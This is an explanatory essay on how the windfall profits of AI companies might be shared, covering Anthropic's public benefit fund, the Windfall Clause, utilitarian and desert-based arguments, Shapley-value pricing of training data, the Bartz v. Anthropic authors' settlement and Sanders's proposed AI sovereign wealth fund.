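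The rule for adding shares is also unclear. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as its baseline. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, the company has passed five steps and the fund can hold 15 per cent. If each step is half of the original baseline, the company has passed 18 steps and the fund can hold 41 per cent. Anthropic said it would publish the thresholds later.

Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He then promised "every kid in America" one share of his company SpaceX. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) puts the value of that gift at about $10.7 billion. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the AI companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries. A utilitarian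 would care about that choice at least as much as the size of the gift.

### Edgeworth and Lerner

The economist Francis Edgeworth gave the classic utilitarian argument for levelling incomes in *The Pure Theory of Taxation* (1897). If two people get the same welfare from the same income, every dollar moved from the richer to the poorer raises their total welfare until their incomes are equal.

Edgeworth was writing about taxes. By his argument, a government that needs a certain sum should cut the highest incomes to a common level before it takes anything from people below that level. Distributing a windfall reverses the procedure. The distributor raises the lowest incomes to the level of the next lowest, then raises both groups together, and continues until the money runs out.

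He did not recommend doing this in full, because he expected people to produce less and evade the tax. He also did not believe that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he argued that people with a greater capacity for happiness should have more, and thought this might help justify the privileges of aristocrats and of men.

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner defended equal incomes on the assumption that people differ in how much they benefit from money, but nobody can tell who benefits more. Suppose Ana and Ben share $100. One of them gets welfare of 2√x from x dollars and the other gets √x, but we don't know which. An equal split gives a total of about 21.2 either way. Giving Ana $80 and Ben $20 yields about 22.4 if Ana benefits more, but only about 17.9 if Ben does. The average of the two is 20.1, so the equal split is the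 better choice.

The result holds for any two welfare functions with diminishing marginal utility. If one person gets x more than half and the other gets x less, each function is equally likely to receive the extra or the shortfall. The shortfall lowers welfare more than the extra raises it, so any unequal split lowers the expected total.

The argument depends on complete ignorance about who gains more. If we thought it slightly more likely that Ana does, we should give her slightly more than half. Milton Friedman pressed this point in a 1947 review of Lerner's book, asking whether Lerner would give enormous incomes to a hundred Americans if we discovered that they were far more efficient than anyone else at turning money into happiness. Someone who consistently maximises total benefit has to say yes, but can reply that nobody has found any such people, while we know a great deal about who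 is poor.

Lerner's argument also concerns people's whole incomes, so it does not support dividing a windfall equally among people who start with very different amounts.

### The world's poorest people

On the logarithmic measure, a dollar counts 100 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $100,000. If the poorer person's income rises to $2,000, the ratio falls to 50.

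We can apply this to the $1.8 trillion that the firm would pay, using a simplified world in which one billion people live on $1,000 a year, six billion on $5,000 and one billion on $50,000. An equal payment of $226 to everyone adds about 0.47 billion units of welfare. Giving all of it to the poorest billion raises their incomes to about $2,800 and adds about 1.03 billion units, more than twice as much. The people in the middle get nothing, because the poorest still have less than they do after the payment.

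American children would not be at the front of this queue. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose writings have influenced many donors in the technology industry, told the reporters of the story in AsiaOne that AI wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty. O'Keefe and colleagues also treat a worldwide distribution as the sensible default. They see this as an advantage over taxes, which mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. (A national ownership fund has the same limitation.)

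### Incentives, leaks and waiting

Edgeworth's levelling takes total income as given, but a sum-maximiser would leave an AI company the smallest reward that still brings the technology forward. Suppose the 20 per cent rate in the third bracket rose to 50 per cent. A firm with $10 trillion in profits would then pay about $4.5 trillion a year, which is $2.7 trillion more than before. Suppose also that its customers gain $30 trillion a year from cheaper and better goods. If the higher rate delays the technology by a month, everyone outside the firm loses a little over $2.6 trillion, which the extra payments make up in about a year. A two-year delay would take more than twenty years to make up. The right rate therefore depends on how investors would respond, which nobody knows for profits this size.

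O'Keefe and colleagues expect the Clause to cause little delay, because windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up only a small part of a company's current value, and because the firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar. They are more worried that investors would move their money to companies that hadn't signed, leaving the more public-spirited developers behind. As one remedy, they suggest paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors. A rule that covered every company would remove the problem, and they say that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace the Clause. Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* ranks taxes above company pledges and private charity for the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*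 (2017) treats the surplus that goes to innovators as a source of inequality that public policy can counter.

Moving money has costs as well. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, with administration, corruption and weaker incentives as the leaks. How much leakage is acceptable depends on the incomes of the giver and the receiver. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, sending the first dollar from someone on $100,000 to someone on $1,000 raises total welfare as long as more than one cent arrives. If the giver is on $50,000 and the receiver is on $40,000, more than 80 cents must arrive.

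A very large gift may lose a larger share of its value than a small one. If a region suddenly has far more money but no more clinics or grain, much of the money will raise prices. The firm's payment would be about eight times what rich countries' governments gave in foreign aid in 2023, which was a little over $200 billion. A careful utilitarian would probably spend slowly at first and learn what works. The Clause's small payments at profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output would let the distributor practise while the stakes were low.

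Money can also do more good if it is given later. Suppose the distributor can earn 10 per cent a year, and the incomes of the people it wants to help are growing by 3 per cent. After ten years each dollar has become $2.59. The recipients are about a third richer, so each dollar does only about three quarters as much good, but the whole sum does 1.9 times as much good as it would have at the start. If the distributor earned only 3 per cent, waiting would gain nothing. People who die in the meantime gain nothing at either rate, which is a strong reason to begin with whatever keeps them alive.

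### Lower prices instead of donations

A company could also share the gains before they become profits. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Schnidman and Korinek find that a lab can create more welfare by charging users lower prices than by extracting large profits.

A high price turns away people who would have benefited. Suppose an AI service costs $10 a month per user to run, and at a price of P dollars, (110 − P) million people subscribe. The most profitable price is $60. Fifty million people then subscribe, the company makes $2.5 billion a month, and the subscribers get $1.25 billion more in value than they pay. If the company gives away its entire profit, everybody else is better off by $3.75 billion. If it charges $10 instead, 100 million people subscribe and they gain $5 billion. The difference comes from the 50 million people who value the service at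 more than it costs to run but less than $60.

These figures are in dollars, but a utilitarian counts welfare. If all the subscribers earn $100,000 and the donated profits go to people on $1,000, the high price with the donation produces much more welfare. Charging only $10 also leaves nothing to cover the cost of training the model. Schnidman and Korinek's idea of varying prices with need partly addresses these problems. A lab can charge full price in rich countries and little in poor ones, as drug companies sometimes do, if customers can't easily resell the service.

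Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a similar conclusion about market power. They argue that a socially minded AI firm should set its price closer to the cost of serving one more user, except perhaps in the very short run, when cheap AI could disrupt the labour market too quickly. Even with low prices, displaced workers would still need some other kind of help. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describe a "double harm" in which these workers can have lower real wages when AI is cheap, and then lose again if providers raise prices.

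The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the Windfall Clause on related grounds, because the Clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Lower prices would benefit customers at any level of company earnings. A company that never earns 1 per cent of world output would pay almost nothing under the Clause, however much its customers overpaid.

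Schnidman and Korinek also find that a lab can increase growth and welfare by using its systems for research and investment before consumption. An hour of computing can be used to write a birthday poem or to help design a malaria vaccine, which helps people for decades. As with investing the distributor's money, the lab should put off consumer uses as long as the return is high enough to make up for later users being richer. They add that labs must pay particular attention to safety, which competition would leave underfunded. Safety matters a great deal to a sum-maximiser because a catastrophe could destroy more welfare than any division of the profits could create.

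### Even shares and the most good

Some people who say AI should benefit everyone mean that it should do as much good as possible, and others mean that everybody should get a share. O'Keefe and colleagues want both. They describe the broadest aim of the distribution as "maximizing expected good produced per dollar received", but they also want the money to reach people of different nationalities, cultures and values. They leave open whether each state or each person should get the same amount, and whether poorer states should get more.

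Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of illness as less. A distributor that maximised the total would spend heavily on cheap ways of preventing deaths in poor countries, and would probably give nothing to a healthy clerk in Ohio who had lost her job to AI.

A utilitarian may still have reasons to spread the money more evenly. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company rich enough to reorder the world's priorities might be wrong about it. Paying everyone something lets them act on their own judgement. It also gives them a stake in keeping the arrangement, which may prevent unrest that would do more harm than the money could do good elsewhere. These predictions could be false. An egalitarian thinks that people are owed equal shares of something that belongs to everyone, so she would keep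 the shares equal even if this did less than half as much good, as in the simplified world above.

One of the main reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give companies for signing the clause is that governments will be less likely to tax or expropriate them. A company that signs for this reason gains most by giving the money to voters who could swing an election in its home country, and very few of them live on $1,000 a year. This is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues want independent decision-makers with a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries.

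### Whether giving is a duty

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the Clause as "supererogatory", meaning it goes beyond what duty requires. Many people see corporate giving this way. They would praise a company for signing but wouldn't say it had done wrong by refusing.

A strict utilitarian rejects this category. If giving the money away does more good than keeping it, the company ought to give it away. Singer made this argument about individuals in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that you ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though it will ruin your clothes. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so we have the same duty to people starving abroad.

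Critics find this too demanding. There is always another child to help, so a person of ordinary means would have to keep giving until she was nearly as poor as the people she was helping, with little left for her family or her own plans. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that nobody has to give more than they would have to if everybody did their part. A utilitarian can answer that the child is still drowning, even if other people should have helped.

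The objection has much less force against a company with windfall profits. Suppose an owner with $10 million loses 18 per cent of it. On the logarithmic measure, her welfare falls by about 0.2 units. If the $1.8 million goes to 1,800 people on $1,000 a year, their incomes double for a year and their combined welfare rises by about 1,250 units. She can still pay for her family and her plans. Some shareholders, however, are ordinary people with pensions, and for them an 18 per cent loss could mean retiring later. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the Clause can't distinguish between rich and poor shareholders. A tax on rich individuals can, so a utilitarian would prefer one if it were available.

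Another complaint is that the directors would be generous with other people's money, which is a good reason to announce the pledge early. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, said in a Boston 25 News story that Anthropic's announcement helped potential investors to "know what they're buying". Investors who buy shares afterwards have accepted the terms. A follower of Nozick could agree, since the company's freely made promise would entitle the distributor to the money, whether or not the company had a duty to make it.

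### Payments that people deserve

Someone who believes in desert can support parts of the Clause for different reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the public pays for much of the basic research, education and infrastructure behind AI, so it seems fair for the public to recover part of its investment. They compare the Clause with contracts for American sports stadiums. A city that helps pay for a stadium sometimes insists on a share of the money if the owner later sells the team at a huge profit. *Democratising AI* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the work of ordinary people, because the data that developers use to train generative AI took centuries of human effort to produce.

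If loss can be a desert base, workers displaced by AI also have a claim. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter paper, proposes that donated money should benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing the harm AI causes. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that people who lose their work to AI would not be at fault, and that voters across the political spectrum are more willing to support people who are not to blame for their situation.

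A desert theorist would object to the rest of the calculation. A sum-maximiser would give priority to a farmer on $1,000 a year who had no part in building AI and lost nothing because of it. A desert theorist may be glad she gets the money, and may think her need gives her another kind of claim, but he won't say she deserves a share of the profits. He would also object if a displaced worker got nothing because she still had $20,000 a year.

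The brackets would trouble him as well, because they depend only on the size of the profit. A firm that earned $10 trillion by curing diseases years before anyone else could have would pay the same as one that earned it by crushing its competitors. A company with a profit of 0.05 per cent of world output would pay nothing, even if it had trained its models on the same books as the other two. A gift that depends on the company becoming one of the richest in history is a poor substitute for paying a novelist who wrote one of those books.

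## Payments to authors whose work trained the models

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had copied without permission. Their case, Bartz v. Anthropic, became a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic settled it for $1.5 billion, the largest known sum in an American copyright case, and authors began to receive payments in November 2026. The settlement compensates them for piracy rather than giving them a share of AI's gains, and a payment based on what their books contributed would be very different.

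### What the settlement pays for

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, removed the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training models on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed the scanning, but not the permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled before a trial on what it owed for that library.

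A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval to Anthropic's settlement with authors on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the fund covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs, and rights holders had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April. The lawyers will receive $101.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

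Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), but payments have started. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website lists the first instalment as about 70 per cent of each award, with the rest due once Anthropic finishes paying into the fund. In Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan put this instalment at about $2,200 per book, which implies a full award of about $3,100.

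To qualify, a book must be on a list of works that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and have a US copyright that was registered in time. An equally good book from the same library earns nothing if nobody registered it. A book that Anthropic bought second-hand and used for training also earns nothing, because Alsup found that lawful.

Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirate libraries. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of them, and complained that it resisted disclosing which copies it used. If Anthropic is right, the authors on the list are being paid for copies that added nothing to Claude, its commercial model.

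The size of the payment comes from the law on damages. The $3,000 per work is four times the usual award in American copyright cases, $750, which is the statutory minimum for ordinary infringement. The maximum is $150,000, so a trial could have cost Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). But the authors could also have lost and received nothing. Every claimed work gets the same amount, whether a best-seller or a little-read manual.

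The author's side and the publisher's side each get half by default, except for textbooks, which have no default split. Gary (2026) reports in *Accord Anthropic* that an association of textbook authors complains that some publishers are claiming 85 to 95 per cent. Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026) reports that the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons is passing its payments to the writers of the game's novels and adventures, to "recognize the creators who built these amazing worlds". The company owns the copyright in these works and could have kept the money, but it thought the writers deserved it.

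### Dividing a joint product

Someone who thinks people deserve pay in proportion to their contribution would want to know how much each book improved the models and how much that improvement earned. The books' contribution is hard to separate from the model developers' because the earnings require both texts and models trained on them.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing joint products in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and record how much the total rises when each of them joins. Then do the same for every possible order of joining. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of the amounts they added:

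φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

Here S is the group that joined before contributor i, and V(S) is what that group can produce by itself.

Suppose a company makes 40 on its own and 100 with texts by outside authors, who make nothing without the company. If the company joins first, it adds 40 and the authors add 60. If the authors join first, they add nothing and the company adds 100. Averaging the two orders gives the company 70 and the authors 30.

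Now suppose there are two bodies of texts, A and B, and either would do. Whichever joins second adds nothing.

| Order of joining | Company adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Company, B, A | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| A, company, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, company | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, company, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, company | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 10 | 10 |

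The authors now get 20 in total, although the finished product is worth as much as before. If they formed an association and offered both sets of texts together or not at all, there would be only two parties again, and the authors would get 30.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this method attractive. The shares add up to the whole value, equal contributors get equal shares, people who add nothing get nothing, and the shares for separate tasks can be added together. People who believe in desert by contribution would want most of this. But the method ignores effort. If two books improve the model equally, a historian who spent ten years on one gets no more than a historian who dictated the other in a week. Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor, since engineers and chip makers could each claim part of the company's 70.

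A book's Shapley value depends heavily on whether other books can replace it. Suppose the company makes $40 billion a year without outside books and $100 billion with half a million of them. If every book adds a separate $120,000, its value is $60,000, because the book joins before the company in half of the possible orders and then adds nothing. If any single book would produce the whole $60 billion gain, each one's value is about 24 cents. Real books are somewhere in between. A second guide to the Roman army adds less than the first, while a grammar of a rare language may have no substitute.

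According to Alsup's order, Anthropic came to value well-written books like the plaintiffs' most highly because its customers wanted Claude to write as well as those authors. It could have trained its models without any books, but it would have spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. If those models would have been just as good, the books' total contribution was only the money Anthropic saved by using them.

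### Measuring the value of training data

Estimates of what training data is worth differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people, even at low wages, to write the data for 64 language models from scratch would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models.

That measures the work that went into the texts, and people can put years into writing that barely improves a model. In another authors' lawsuit, Kadrey v. Meta, an expert for Meta reported that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06 per cent, which Meta called no different from noise. Meta stood to gain from a low estimate, but even a small percentage can be worth a lot. If a company's earnings rose in proportion to performance, a 0.06 per cent improvement would add $60 million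 to earnings of $100 billion.

To calculate Shapley values, researchers treat each training example or source as a contributor and define V(S) as the performance of a model trained on the examples in S, as *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes. An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible combination of sources. Twenty sources would require more than a million models, and for the books in the Anthropic settlement the number of models would have more than 145,000 digits.

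*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* avoids this problem by drawing 64 random orders and training stand-in models that need less computation. Valuing the settlement's books one by one with this method could still take about 31 million training runs. The estimates would also be unstable. In the example with two interchangeable bodies of texts, the true shares are 10 each, but an estimate from 64 random orders typically misses by almost 3. The two could easily come out at 7 and 13, which is a poor basis for payment.

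Researchers have found faster ways to estimate Shapley values. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, train a separate model to predict the values, and report techniques that can make this training about a hundred times faster. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, group similar documents and value each group as a whole. In their tests on Amazon product reviews, equal shares took little computation but were "highly unfair". The Bartz settlement also uses equal shares, but the comparison is loose because Ye and Yoganarasimhan studied documents that a chatbot consults while writing a summary, where it is much easier to see which sources mattered than after training.

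All these methods also require someone to choose a test. A medical textbook looks valuable on a test of medical knowledge and nearly worthless on a test of storytelling, and neither score measures what customers would pay. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* concludes that valuing each text in a large dataset is generally intractable, though it mainly argues that the people who wrote those texts should be paid.

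### Data as labour

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl want to pay many people besides authors. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), they and three co-authors object that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. The five would instead treat data as labour, which the people who produce it can sell.

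They argue that a machine-learning system depends on the people whose writing, pictures and corrections it learned from. When a system appears to replace a translator, the company behind it is partly selling the unpaid work of thousands of other translators. These people get nothing because a few large companies do most of the collecting, and no individual can bargain with them. If companies had to pay, people would have a reason to produce better data, and unions of data workers could negotiate the price. Lanier has since argued for "data dignity", under which a system would trace its outputs to the people who influenced them most and credit or pay them.

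Many authors have already received payment for their books. A carpenter who sells a table to a restaurant isn't owed a percentage of the restaurant's profits. But the carpenter knew what restaurants do with tables and could set his price accordingly, whereas a novelist who signed a contract in 1995 didn't know that anyone would train a language model on her book. People who wrote helpful answers on public forums charged nothing for them.

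Mulligan's view that nobody deserves economic rent is less favorable to the authors. The novelist wrote her book for the royalties she expected in 1995, so anything an AI company pays her now is rent. Someone who would tax away an AI investor's unexpected gains for this reason should tax away hers too.

People also learn from books without paying the author for what they do with the knowledge. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Alsup compared training with the way human readers absorb a book and later draw on it to write something new. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, rejected the comparison, pointing out that a single person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

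Chhabria's point is a good one. It shows that a model may harm authors by taking their readers, which gives them a claim based on loss, but it doesn't show that they deserve pay for their contribution. If contribution alone were enough, a crime writer who learned her craft from Agatha Christie would owe Christie's heirs part of her income, and most people don't believe that. So an author who wants to charge Anthropic but not other novelists needs another reason, such as the harm or the lack of consent.

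Payments could also be tiny. If a company gave 30 per cent of a $10 billion profit to two billion people whose words and pictures were in its data, each would receive $1.50, and finding them all might cost more than that. The same share of a $10 trillion profit would give each person $1,500, which would be welcome but not enough to live on in a rich country. Much of what a model learns, like ordinary grammar, can't be traced to anyone. None of this defeats the claim that contributors deserve payment, since someone who contributed very little deserves very little, but it is a bigger problem for the hope that data payments could replace lost wages.

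### Paying for the next book

A utilitarian has no reason to pay authors simply because their books were useful. Payment can't bring about books that already exist, but it can do good by encouraging people to write new ones or by reaching people who badly need the money.

Suppose a writer would need $30,000 to make a new gardening guide worth her time. She used to expect $40,000 from sales, but now that people ask a chatbot instead, she expects $20,000 and doesn't write it. If readers and chatbot users would together have gained $200,000 from the guide, everyone is worse off. A payment of $10,000 would be enough for her to write it, and a larger payment wouldn't produce any more guides. Paying a poet who would write for nothing wouldn't produce any more poems. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market with many creators and one AI company, and finds that people have too little incentive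 to create when their work can be used for free.

The Bartz settlement provides little of this encouragement, because it covers past piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy one copy of the new gardening guide and train on it, so the author can count on only one extra sale. Courts may decide later cases differently. Music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers are suing Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026).

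The payments also aren't aimed at people in need. The same $3,000 would do far more good for people living on $1,000 a year than for an author on $60,000. A utilitarian would therefore pay authors only enough to keep useful books coming and spend the rest where it would do more good. She would also worry that a generous rule for authors might leave the industry with even fewer competitors and raise prices for its customers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* warns that only the richest companies could pay the creators of training data on a large scale.

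The penalty for piracy can still do some good by deterring theft. If a used book costs $10 and a thief who is made to pay owes $3,000, stealing saves money only if the chance of having to pay is below about one in 300. The penalty deters theft just as well if the $3,000 goes to a hospital in Malawi. But authors would then have much less reason to spend two years suing, and if nobody had sued, Anthropic would have kept its library and its money.

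## A public stake in AI companies

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. Unlike the Bartz settlement, which pays the owners of particular books, the bill would benefit the public as a whole. Sanders argues that nearly everyone helped to make AI, so everyone should own part of it.

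### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would be a claim on half as much of the company.

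The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots or very large models. Companies that also do other business, as Google and Microsoft do, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the public would own half of only those operations. New companies would owe the tax once they passed the threshold.

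The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Seven commissioners would run it, with no more than four from the same party. They would vote the shares and appoint representatives to the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, and could lawfully do so at the expense of the other shareholders.

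Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value from current share prices. An annual payout of 5 per cent of $7 trillion would be $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. Congress would have to approve the spending, and could choose to fund health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques.

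It is not clear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout can force the fund to sell its shares. Unless it sold some anyway, it would depend on company dividends, and OpenAI is still losing money. If the companies paid out 1 per cent of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

The bill had no number when Sanders published its text on 18 June. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under the Republicans.

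### What OpenAI and Trump have proposed

OpenAI had called for a "Public Wealth Fund" two months earlier. Gardels quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out who would fund it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "early and exploratory".

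Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that companies above a certain size should hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own half of each company after about 28 years, even though the proposal sounds far milder than Sanders's levy.

President Trump also said in early June that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. In a later interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs but said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The likely model, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government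 Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, is a 2025 deal in which the government invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its stock, without a board seat.

If a government buys shares in an AI company and the price rises, the public is entitled to the profit, like any other investor, because it paid for the shares. Nobody has to decide who deserves the gains from AI. Sanders wants the government to get the shares without paying for them, so he needs to explain why the public has a claim to them.

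### The claim that everyone helped

Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes a Senate speech on 1 June in which Sanders said the wealth from AI must benefit humanity because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. According to Broadband Breakfast, he counts every email, every article and "every tweet that you send out" as part of that knowledge. This is an argument from desert, since it holds that the public deserves a share of the wealth because it contributed the knowledge.

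He makes two other arguments in the bill's opening findings. One is that a few oligarchs "have essentially stolen" the work of hundreds of millions of people. If so, justice requires the companies to compensate the people they stole from, and anyone whose work they never used would get nothing. Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use makes the charge harder to defend legally. The other is that AI is a public resource, like oil under public land. The public might then own a share without deserving it.

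The argument from collective knowledge is older than today's AI. In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), the political economist Gar Alperovitz and the policy researcher Lew Daly argue that most modern wealth comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up. An American worker today produces many times as much in an hour as one did in 1870 without working many times as hard, because she has electricity and computers, which she didn't invent. They conclude that people who get rich with the help of this inheritance deserve only a small part of their fortunes, and that society has a good claim to much of the rest.

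They build on the economist Robert Solow's 1957 estimate that technical change accounted for about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Solow measured technical change as the growth left over after allowing for extra machinery and buildings. His figure therefore includes inventions by people alive at the time, as well as better schooling and management, so it does not measure how much the dead contributed.

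If the right figure is large, it changes the division greatly. Suppose two people earn $1 million and $100,000, and nine tenths of each income comes from inherited knowledge. If each keeps the remaining tenth and they split the other $990,000 equally, they end up with $595,000 and $505,000.

Someone who thinks, like Hurka, that economic desert is about ratios could object that both people had the same inheritance, yet one produced ten times as much. The inheritance explains why both are richer than their great-grandparents, but not why one is richer than the other. Alperovitz and Daly could answer that the higher earner may have had better access to it, through good schools or a family that could afford university.

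The argument does not lead to 50 per cent in particular, because an advocate could use Shapley's method to defend almost any percentage by changing how the partners are counted. The method gives 50 per cent if we treat human knowledge and one company as two partners who produce nothing without each other. If any one of five companies could have built the same system, knowledge gets five sixths and the companies share the other sixth. If we count ten indispensable bodies of knowledge as separate partners alongside one company, the company gets an eleventh.

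### Five reasons to share with the world

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue more carefully that everyone in the world has a claim to some material benefit from technologies as powerful and useful as advanced AI. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.) They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

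Their argument from human rights is that people are entitled to essentials such as food, health care and schooling. If AI becomes the best way to provide these, people have a claim to its benefits, but only until they have the essentials.

Their argument from beneficence has no such limit. Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. This is less demanding than utilitarianism, which would require the act even if the sacrifice were large. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think we should measure the sacrifice against the size of the benefit, so a company might have to give up billions if the world would gain trillions.

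They also argue from the luck of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. If it's unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, luckier people have a responsibility to help, and technology is a powerful way to do so. They add that the global rules of trade and property shape everybody's life and leave many people in severe poverty, and that AI developers, who benefit from this system, should help to correct its injustices.

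None of these arguments depends on what the recipients have done, so a farmer who has never been online has as good a claim as a programmer, and often a better one. Only the argument from what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the "global tree of knowledge" resembles Sanders's. They give it in two forms, one about inheriting knowledge and one about producing it today.

The argument about inheritance treats science as a practice that many generations have kept up for the common good. Modern computers use the logic of Leibniz and Boole, who died long before anyone could build one. Under a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, scientists accept that people who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. AI companies draw heavily on that stock, so they owe something back.

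An AI company may need to do more than publish its research. Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish, though a company that withholds one for safety can still offer useful products. Even when publishing is safe, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a company contributes more fully by putting some of its earnings into the health and education of people who will sustain science in the future. Many people who could have become inventors never do because they grow up poor.

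Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about present-day production is that everyone who contributes to a joint effort, even indirectly, should get something back. They quote the philosopher John Broome's principle that weaker claims require some satisfaction too. Building a modern AI system takes researchers and data, but also schools, power stations, roads, trade and political stability. Miners dig up rare earths, teachers train future engineers and taxpayers fund laboratories. AI companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments reach everyone who contributed or reward them fairly.

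Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve larger returns than other people, and that developers should get a fair return for their effort and investment. But they reject an exclusive right to the benefits. They point out that a person who claims such a right imposes a duty on everyone else to leave the invention alone, and that it's hard to see how she could create that duty just by inventing something.

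### Debts to people who have died

Many of the people who built up the stock of knowledge are dead, and a dividend can't reward them. Even if Boole deserved part of the profits from computing, it doesn't follow that a stranger alive today deserves it in his place. Boole's descendants would have a better claim as his heirs, but it would be a claim of entitlement rather than desert, since they did nothing to develop his logic.

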